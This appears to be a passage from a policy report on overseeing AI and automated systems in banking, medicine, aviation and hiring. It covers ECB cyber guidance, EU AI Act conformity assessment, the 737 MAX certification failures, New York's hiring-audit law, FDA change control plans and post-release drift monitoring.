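By late May, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, was telling banks to speed up technology repairs, while US regulators had set no formal expectations (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). On 7 July, the head of ECB banking supervision, Claudia Buch, wrote to the banks' chief executives and asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The request also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi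 and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) describes a lasting change in the speed and scale of attacks rather than an entirely new kind of risk.

Buch's immediate priorities are mostly familiar. Banks should know what software they run, protect internet-facing systems, patch faster and in larger volumes, and check that their suppliers can keep up. Over the longer term, they should replace outdated systems and practise recovering from fast, large attacks. She advises banks to assume that intruders will get through the outer defences, which makes dividing a network into separate sections as important as guarding its edge. Banks may use AI tools to find flaws in their own systems, provided that people oversee the tools.

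Faster patching is also risky, because a hurried change can break a payment system as thoroughly as an attack can. Buch acknowledges this by asking for procedures that allow rapid repair while keeping systems stable. A bank cannot patch software that a supplier controls, so contracts matter too. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* notes that DORA already specifies terms that banks must include in contracts with technology suppliers.

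Other EU bodies also worked within existing law. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, issued a warning on the same day as Buch's letter. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities are working with national supervisors to clarify what current rules require, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

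Banks argued that supervision was taking up specialists they needed for repairs. AFME, a lobby group for banks in European financial markets, asked the ECB to delay inspections and DORA's threat-led tests and to cancel an annual questionnaire on technology risk. The ECB's July letter postponed the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. It did not announce a general delay to the threat-led tests. Treating the questionnaire and the tests differently is sensible because the questionnaire mainly records what a bank already knows, while a red team may find a way in that the bank has missed. Even so, a test that occupies the same staff for months can delay urgent repairs.

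In its latest annual review, the ECB found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Buch had told banks to promptly address weaknesses that supervisors had already identified, some of them in a 2024 stress test.

US regulators mostly asked banks questions. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October the Federal Reserve and two other agencies were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed AI, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The security company CrowdStrike had already reported that a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code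 to hack South Korean banks. The OCC's November framework for examiners also includes cybersecurity.

### The dispute over US bank examiners

While the threat was growing, US regulators were making it harder for examiners to criticise banks. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition of the "unsafe or unsound" practices that justify action against a bank. Critics objected in a February letter that examiners would have to show that harm was likely, not just possible, and material (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The proposal also limited "matters requiring attention", the formal notices that tell a bank to fix a problem. According to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026), the two agencies finalised standards in August 2026 that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far they can look back. The Federal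 Reserve had meanwhile announced a 30% cut in its supervision staff.

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve justifies this approach by citing Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. According to a July letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website, she believes supervisors did not sufficiently understand or act on the material risks that contributed to the failure. A bank with a hundred open findings may well start with the easiest ones. Campbell reported that in late September Bowman called on boards and managers to work actively to prevent cyber incidents, but wanted supervision to reflect a bank's size and complexity.

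Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, drew the opposite conclusion. In June she had asked the administration for stronger rules on bank supervision, finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and outside suppliers. In October she urged regulators to scrap the new limits on examiners, Law360 reported. She and other Democrats had already argued that the proposed definition would force examiners to ignore unlikely but catastrophic events, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*.

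Their objection is particularly strong for cybersecurity. A flaw with a 1% chance each year of costing a bank $2 billion has an expected cost of $20 million a year, but the loss is unlikely. An examiner usually cannot even establish that the chance is 1%, for the same reason the FDA gave up calculating the likelihood of attacks on medical devices. If she has to prove that harm is likely before she can act, she may have to wait until someone has broken in.

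Regulators can address Bowman's concern about trivial findings without that standard of proof. They could rank weaknesses by how easily someone could exploit them and how much damage that would cause, and let examiners insist on repairs to the worst. The ECB reduced paperwork in July while still demanding action on known flaws, so a supervisor can lighten a bank's workload without making serious problems harder to criticise.

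## Who does the checking

A reviewer needs the information to find a serious flaw and the power to stop the system from being used, but few reviewers have both. A developer may assess its own system, have a separate internal team review it, pay an outside body to do so or submit it to a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring model can assess itself, while the maker of a sepsis alert needs a certificate from an outside body. Evidence from the Boeing 737 MAX and from New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows how checks paid for by the company under review can fail.

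### Who pays, who sees and who can refuse

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the reviewer sees | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own assessment | The developer | Everything the developer has | The developer's managers |
| Internal review and audit | The company | Everything the company has, which may exclude a vendor's model | Senior managers or the board |
| Paid outside body | The company | Whatever the law or the contract provides | The outside body, if the law requires its certificate; otherwise the company |
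| Regulator | Taxpayers, fees from companies, or both | What the company submits, and what the regulator has the powers and staff to demand | The regulator |

Developers know most about their own systems, including which earlier versions failed. But the managers who decide whether a result is good enough may also be responsible for the launch date. Large banks therefore add two internal checks. Validators provide the "effective challenge" that supervisors expect, and internal auditors examine whether the validators did their work properly. The auditors report to the board, although the bank pays their salaries.

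Knowing who pays a checker is not enough to judge its independence, because companies also help to fund some regulators. The FDA charges device makers for reviewing their applications, and the OCC funds itself with fees from the banks it supervises. Device makers cannot choose a different regulator in place of the FDA, but they can choose among the EU's notified bodies, and a body known for refusing certificates may lose customers.

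### The AI Act's two procedures

The simpler procedure, in Annex VI of the AI Act, is called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that its technical documentation shows the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI, and that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system, and nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale.

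An authority can demand the file afterwards. For a bank's credit model, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. A provider that fails to meet its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If the evidence and tests are not enough, it can request access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate or refuses one and explains why.

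According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, use internal control, but biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need a notified body. Their providers can usually choose the body, but if police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does the assessment.

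A different party therefore checks each of the three example systems. The provider of the default model assesses its own system. A notified body reviews the sepsis alert under the medical device rules, and Annex VII also gives the body powers to examine the data and the model. EASA certifies aircraft under aviation law, so the runway detector follows neither procedure.

The Act limits outside assessment in an initial phase because, according to its preamble, certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the other risks it covers. The Commission can later extend outside assessment under Annex VII to credit scoring. The reasoning is practical, but the limit lets providers judge whether their own systems' accuracy is "appropriate", a standard the Act does not define. A bank's validators and supervisors may challenge that judgment. A software company that sells credit scores to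 lenders may have no comparable reviewers, so its customers have more reason to test the model themselves.

### Notified-body capacity

Outside assessment also takes time. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, covers 41 of the 52 bodies designated at the end of 2025. By then, those 41 had received 25,978 applications under the Medical Device Regulation and issued 13,953 certificates. The difference of about 12,000 only roughly measures the queue, because bodies refuse some applications and companies withdraw others.

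The gap widened in 2025, when the bodies issued about 4,300 certificates, down from 4,800 in 2024, and received about 5,000 new applications. At that pace, they would need almost three years to clear a queue of 12,000, even if no more applications arrived. These figures cover all kinds of medical device, and the same organisations will have extra requirements to check under the AI Act.

Instituto Pedro Nunes' *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises an earlier survey for the Commission. In that survey, 60% of notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to issue a certificate covering both the quality system and the product, and another 29% took 19 to 24 months. The manufacturer had the file for 58% of the time on average, so hiring more reviewers would shorten only part of the process, and better applications might help as much.

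The AI Act's requirements start to apply to medical devices in August 2028. If the review takes 24 months, the maker of a new sepsis alert launched that month would have had to apply in August 2026, before the main technical standards existed. More than half of EU device companies had cut their product range to cope with the complexity of the device regulations, according to a study for the Commission cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*.

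### How MCAS came to rely on one sensor

The FAA has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do part of its checking, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner and the manufacturer knows the design best. At Boeing, these employees acted on the FAA's behalf when they confirmed that a design met the rules.

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS followed rules written by engineers and did not use AI. It could activate on a reading from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

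On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", according to *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the engineering blog Satcom Guru that draws on the Lion Air accident report. US rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had rated the malfunction as catastrophic.

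The lower rating depended on pilots correcting the fault quickly. Federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Satcom Guru adds that a malfunctioning MCAS could activate repeatedly, so its total effect on the aircraft had no practical limit.

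After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the pilots had not responded as the hazard assessment assumed. The NTSB noted that Boeing had followed FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous warnings might affect a crew.

### What the delegated reviewers and the FAA knew

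The House committee's staff found several cases in which Boeing's delegated reviewers had relevant information that apparently did not reach the FAA.

| When | What at least one delegated reviewer knew | What the FAA heard from them |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | The test pilot's slow response; four reviewers knew of it | The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing planned not to emphasise MCAS as a "new function", partly to avoid extra certification work and pilot training; a reviewer agreed | The committee had no evidence that the reviewer told the FAA |
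| 2016 | Pilots might struggle with repeated MCAS activation, and faulty sensor data could affect the system; a reviewer raised both concerns inside Boeing | The reviewer did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing was delivering aircraft whose warning of a disagreement between the two sensors did not work | The reviewer took no action to inform the FAA |

The House committee acknowledged that not all these cases broke FAA rules. For example, Boeing did not have to share the simulator result. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the reviewers who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

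Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes a review by aviation authorities from several countries. The review found that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work because it knew too little about MCAS and had limited involvement. *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

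A delegated reviewer had identified two of the central dangers two years before the first crash, but the people with authority to refuse certification did not learn of the concerns, so the failure was not simply a lack of expertise. Giving the FAA more of the work might not have been enough, because the House committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing.

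### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but restricted it. The House committee's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020) describes the main changes:

- The FAA cannot delegate findings on critical design features, including novel ones, until it has validated the assumptions about how people will respond.
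- Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new delegated reviewer at companies that design aircraft and major components.
- Supervisors at airliner manufacturers face penalties for interfering with delegated reviewers, and neither the company nor the FAA can forbid the reviewers to talk to FAA staff.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, airlines and pilots, including details of systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

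The law also bars the FAA from raising an employee's pay solely for meeting a certification deadline. *ACSAA Section By Section*, from Senator Cantwell's office, notes that the law repealed a never-used FAA power to delegate still more of the certification process. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that companies may not give delegated reviewers non-certification work that conflicts with their duties.

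These changes address the failures in the MCAS case more directly than a ban on delegation would. The manufacturer still pays the reviewers, but they have a protected way to reach the regulator. For a runway detector, the FAA would probably have to validate the assumption that pilots will notice a wrong position in time, and only then could it delegate that part of the review. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule for changed versions of older aircraft.

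### New York City's mandatory audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares results by race and sex, using the same kind of ratio that lenders use for approval rates, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

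For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents as job applicants would. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent later.

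The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Two companies could use the same software and decide differently. An employer that posted no audit might have no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

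Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, the customary warning level. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market scored below that level, and several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor result can give an applicant evidence for a lawsuit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, which may be less than a discrimination case would cost.

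*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) examined 116 audits published by November 2024. 16% of the reports containing these audits relied on test data rather than records of real applicants. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Other audits pooled records from several employers, so a company could rely on an audit that contained little or no information about its own hiring.

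Missing information about applicants could also change the result. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would fall from 45% to 30% and the ratio to 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to each group in the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The share was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

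The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible city department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

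The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city, citing limited resources, refused to create a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. Their firm sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement.

### What carries over to medicine, banking and aviation

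Null compliance is possible wherever a company decides for itself whether a rule applies. If a hospital cannot find its sepsis model on the FDA's list of authorised devices, it cannot tell whether the model is exempt or should have been reviewed. A bank examiner is better placed, because the bank's model inventory should include systems that nobody outside the bank knows about. The AI Act also reduces the problem by requiring providers to register systems that they consider low-risk and therefore exempt from the Annex III duties.

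Public reporting can discourage companies from looking for problems. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce that risk, but the regulator needs staff who can recognise a poor audit. The city had technical experts in another office but did not consult them when judging possible violations.

The comparison with New York's Local Law 144 is limited because an aircraft needs approval before it flies and a notified body can refuse a medical device certificate, but the law does not let an auditor or the city block a hiring tool just because its impact ratio is low. The closest parallel is a credit model whose provider assesses itself and then sells it to many lenders. Like an employer in New York, a lender may have to answer for the results without being able to inspect the model.

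### How much an auditor can see

An auditor's access determines which faults an audit can find. The table uses the default model as its example.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only ("black-box") | Submit applications, compare scores and change one fact at a time | Rare faults, and errors in the training data |
| The model's internals ("white-box") | Read the decision trees or weights, search for harmful inputs and attempt formal proofs | Whether the developers chose the right data and the right outcome to predict |
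| Data and records ("outside-the-box") | Check for leaked test cases, read earlier results and interview developers | Faults in the model that the records do not mention |

An auditor who can only question a model can detect a large difference in how it treats two groups, but is much less likely to find rare faults. If a model fails on 1 application in 100,000, an auditor who submits 10,000 random ones has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. With access to the model's trees, the auditor can look for branches that produce extreme scores and test those directly.

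Part of the problem with Epic's first sepsis model was how the company defined sepsis. An auditor would look for that definition in the development records, because access to the model's internals would not reveal it. The records could also contain poor test results that the company had not published.

Wright and colleagues explain that most employers lease their hiring tools, and that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's model and training data. An auditor can still calculate ratios between groups from the employer's records, but may be unable to find out why one group did worse. Whatever their access, auditors also have to confirm that the version they review is the one people will use.

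### Independence, liability and accreditation

An experiment with pollution auditors, published in 2013, suggests that who chooses the auditor matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. AI audits are also harder to recheck than measurements of chimney emissions.

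Liability gives auditors another reason to be careful. An auditor that isn't liable for careless approvals can compete by being quick and lenient, while one that is liable for every injury the system causes may refuse difficult work or charge more than small companies can afford. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability or does the assessment itself, but the provider remains responsible for compliance.

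The PIP breast implant scandal shows why an auditor's legal duties need to be specific. PIP, a French company, had filled implants with unapproved industrial silicone, although the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty under the old device law to test products or make surprise visits, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. EU law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

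Accreditation means that a recognised authority checks whether the auditor is competent. Accreditation would have helped to exclude auditors who tested hiring tools on random numbers. But strict entry requirements limit the number of auditors, and a shortage can cause delays, as the queue for medical device certificates shows. Accreditation must also match the work, because someone qualified to assess a company's AI procedures may not know how to design a clinical test of a sepsis model.

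Companies object that outside audits are expensive and expose trade secrets. The cost argument is strong for simple systems and small companies, especially if several customers demand separate audits of the same product. A shared core test could avoid some of that duplication, and each hospital or bank would then test only what is specific to its own use.

Confidentiality is a better reason to control auditors' access than to refuse it. An auditor can work on the developer's premises or query the model through a secure connection without taking a copy. A company may still reasonably refuse a reviewer who also works for a competitor, though such conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when few people have the necessary expertise.

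### Health AI assurance laboratories

Many hospitals have neither the staff nor enough patient records to test an AI model well. In a December 2023 article in the medical journal JAMA, Nigam Shah of Stanford and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories. A developer would submit its model, and a laboratory would test it on patient records from places whose data the developer had not used. Hospitals could then compare products on the same cases. The Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, promoted the idea.

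Officials from the FDA and ONC helped write the proposal. In 2024, Republican members of Congress objected that the FDA might outsource part of its job to organisations with a stake in the results. The coalition included large technology companies, and some of the medical centres likely to run laboratories also develop AI or work with companies that do. A start-up might therefore have to send its model to an institution that was helping a competitor. Officials in the Trump administration have also opposed giving the coalition a regulatory role.

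Supporters of testing laboratories can argue that leaving every hospital to test for itself favours rich hospitals and large vendors. A small rural hospital may see too few sepsis cases in a year to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Random assignment of models to laboratories, publication of every result and rules on ownership would reduce conflicts of interest, although developers would have less control over when poor results were published.

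The laboratories' technical limitation is harder to remove, because one alert threshold may not suit every hospital. Epic's second model needed a much lower threshold at Michigan than at Emory. If a laboratory recommended a threshold between the two, Michigan would miss more cases and Emory's staff would receive more alerts. Epic released free software in 2024 that hospitals can use to test models on their own records, but a hospital still needs someone to run it and interpret the results. A laboratory could reject a poor model before hundreds of hospitals bought it, but each hospital would still have to set and test its own threshold.

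## Updates, monitoring and incident reports after release

An approval, certificate or validation report covers one version of a system, tested at one time. After release, the developer updates the system, the patients or borrowers change, and users adapt to it. For example, nurses may learn to ignore a sepsis alert, which can make the model less useful even if its accuracy has not changed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA's rules for devices assume a product will stay largely the same once it is in use. Later changes generally require another application, though the agency now lets makers get some authorised in advance. It is harder to find out whether a released system still works, partly because using the system can change the data used to evaluate it.

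### The FDA's change control plans

A device maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), appeared in August 2025 and replaced the FDA's December 2024 edition. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, summarises the three parts of a plan:

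- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance.
- The modification protocol specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the maker will introduce the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

The 2024 edition recommended a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. It allowed automatic updates, and it allowed updates to differ between hospitals if the plan describes the local conditions that justify the difference.

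### Retraining the sepsis alert

Suppose a company sells an FDA-authorised sepsis alert that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 15% of patients without sepsis. Its plan lets the company retrain the model every year on newer records to reduce false alarms. Under the protocol, false alarms must fall significantly, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie entirely above 75%.

The retrained model wrongly flags 12% of patients without sepsis. If 20 in every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, false alarms fall from 147 to about 118 per 1,000. The model catches 79% of the sepsis cases in the new test set. If that set contains 1,000 sepsis cases, the confidence interval runs from about 76% to 81%, and the company can release the update. With only 200, the interval runs from about 73% to 84%, and the company has to keep the old version or collect more cases.

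The fixed minimum also prevents a gradual decline. If the company compared each version only with the one before and accepted a loss of up to 5 percentage points, three updates that each lost 4 points would reduce sensitivity from 80% to 68%. In a similar FDA example, the maker of software that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive care patients compares every update with the original device.

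The table applies the FDA's other examples to the sepsis alert.

| Change | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer records, with all pass marks met | No | The maker followed the plan |
| The same retraining, tested against a different definition of sepsis | Very likely | The maker departed from the protocol |
| A new claim that the alert predicts sepsis before it begins, when the original only detected it | Yes | The plan did not include this use |
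| A version that sends alerts to patients at home | Yes | Patients face risks that the plan did not assess |
| A different threshold at each hospital | Not if the plan covers it | The plan must describe when and how thresholds may differ |

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order against the maker. The agency does not intend to re-examine changes that follow the plan, so the maker's own staff decide whether an update has passed. The FDA may see only a summary of the change when the maker next applies for something else.

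One company has used a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. For patient subgroups, the company compared the new version with the previous one, so small losses in one group could add up over several updates.

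### How many devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found a change control plan for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of these plans, 72% had all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. They call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified.

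According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a plan can cover only changes the maker foresees when it applies, and this limit may be one barrier. A company may learn what needs changing only after hospitals have used the product for a year. Other companies may not intend to retrain their models, in which case a plan would be of little use to them.

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts changes from reassessment if the provider planned them in its original conformity assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. EU device law has no such exemption yet, although a revision the Commission proposed in December 2025 would add one. Without it, makers often sell a model that never changes, even as the patient population does, because of the cost of reassessment. A bank, by contrast, needs no outside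 permission to retrain its model for predicting loan defaults.

### Detecting drift from inputs and outputs

Drift is a change in a system's data or performance after release. The quickest way to look for it is to compare the inputs with those on which developers built the model. Banks often use the population stability index, which sorts applicants into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

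Suppose 40% of past applicants had high credit scores, 40% had middling scores and 20% had low ones. This year, 20% have high scores, 40% have middling scores and 40% have low ones. The high and low bands each add 0.14 to the population stability index and the middle band adds nothing, so the index is 0.28. By convention, a value above 0.25 calls for an investigation.

The index can raise a false alarm, because a model may predict just as well for the new mix of applicants. It can also miss a serious failure. In the US mortgage case, borrowers with the same recorded scores had become riskier, and comparing scores alone would not have revealed the change.

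Outputs are equally quick to check. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% in the weeks around the start of the pandemic, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. The alert count showed at once that something had changed, but not how many of the extra alerts were correct. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, but it can also cause fever and fast breathing in patients without sepsis.

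### Why outcomes mislead

The most direct check is to compare predictions with what later happened. This is slow for loans. For the sepsis alert, it can give the wrong result even when the records are complete, because staff act on the predictions.

Suppose 150 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags 100 of them, along with 200 patients who would not develop it. Its true sensitivity is 67%, and a third of its alerts are correct. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 40. The hospital's records now show 60 flagged patients with sepsis and 50 whom the model missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 55% and only 20% of its alerts appear correct. Effective treatment has made the model look less accurate than it is. If the developer retrains it on these records, it may learn that patients like those 40 are at low risk and stop flagging them.

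A sepsis alert can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The alert prompts doctors to take cultures and give antibiotics, which researchers often use to identify sepsis, so some flagged patients may count as septic only because of the alert. If the measured accuracy changes, a hospital may be unable to tell whether the model or the staff's behaviour has changed.

Hospitals can reduce the problem by introducing the alert on a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing them with wards that do not have it yet. They can also run a new version in the background before showing its output to staff. Once every ward relies on the alert, withholding it from some patients to measure its effect is much harder to justify.

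A bank can observe repayment only on the loans it approves. If it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of those loans default, it knows that most of the approvals were sound, but not whether 8% or 40% of the other 300 applicants would have defaulted. If its model wrongly refuses people with short credit histories, the bank will have no repayment records from them to reveal the mistake, and retraining on approved loans can preserve it. To get some of the missing data, the bank can approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and accept some losses. It can also look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders, though this leaves out those who found no other lender.

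The runway detector is easier to monitor because its output doesn't change the runway's position. Engineers can compare each calculated position with satellite navigation data after the flight. They still need to record every time a pilot took over, because a landing won't reveal an error that the pilot corrected in time.

### What organisations have to report

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The table compares this requirement with the main reporting rules in the three sectors.

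| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | The provider, within 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
| FDA device reporting | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | The maker, within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; hospitals report deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days |
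| EU aviation occurrence reporting | Events that may pose a significant safety risk, including near misses | Pilots, engineers and other staff within 72 hours; their organisation then has another 72 |
| US bank incident rule | A computer failure or attack that seriously disrupts the bank, or is likely to | The bank, within 36 hours of deciding that the incident qualifies |
| EU's DORA | A major technology incident | The financial company, within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |

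Under Article 73, providers of medical devices will report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires them to report deaths and injuries. The runway detector falls under the aviation rule instead.

These rules work best for sudden, visible events. A sepsis alert with a stated sensitivity of 80% will miss one case in five when it is working normally, so a single missed patient does not show that it has malfunctioned. If its sensitivity falls to 60% over two years, there may be no single event to report. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, notes that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot capture gradual decline because such decline is not a reportable event. The bank rules have a similar gap, since they cover outages and break-ins but not a loan-default model that runs without faults and predicts badly.

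Aviation comes closest to solving the problem, because its rules cover near misses and limit when employers can punish staff who report honest mistakes. A pilot who noticed that the detector had chosen a taxiway, took over and landed safely would have good reason to report it, whereas a nurse who spotted sepsis before the alert went off would usually have no duty to tell the FDA or the maker.

### Recalls and adverse-event reports

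A US recall may involve only a repair or a warning to users, without taking the product off the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, or 6.3%. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate in earlier research on all 510(k) devices. Some devices had several recalls, so that percentage does not describe the typical device. Only 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year.

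In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, many of them probably also in the other study, and found that 43 had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. Their count stops in August 2024, about three months before the other study's.

Both papers link recalls to weak evidence before release. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. In the later study, by Ren and colleagues, makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjustment for other factors, recalls were most clearly linked to missing information on whether a device had such a study, but even that estimate was compatible with no effect.

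The AI may not have caused all of these recalls. In a stronger pattern in the same data, makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware but only 2.1% of software sold alone, so some recalls may have concerned a faulty cable or scanner. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices studied by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, but a large company may also have more customers to notice a fault.

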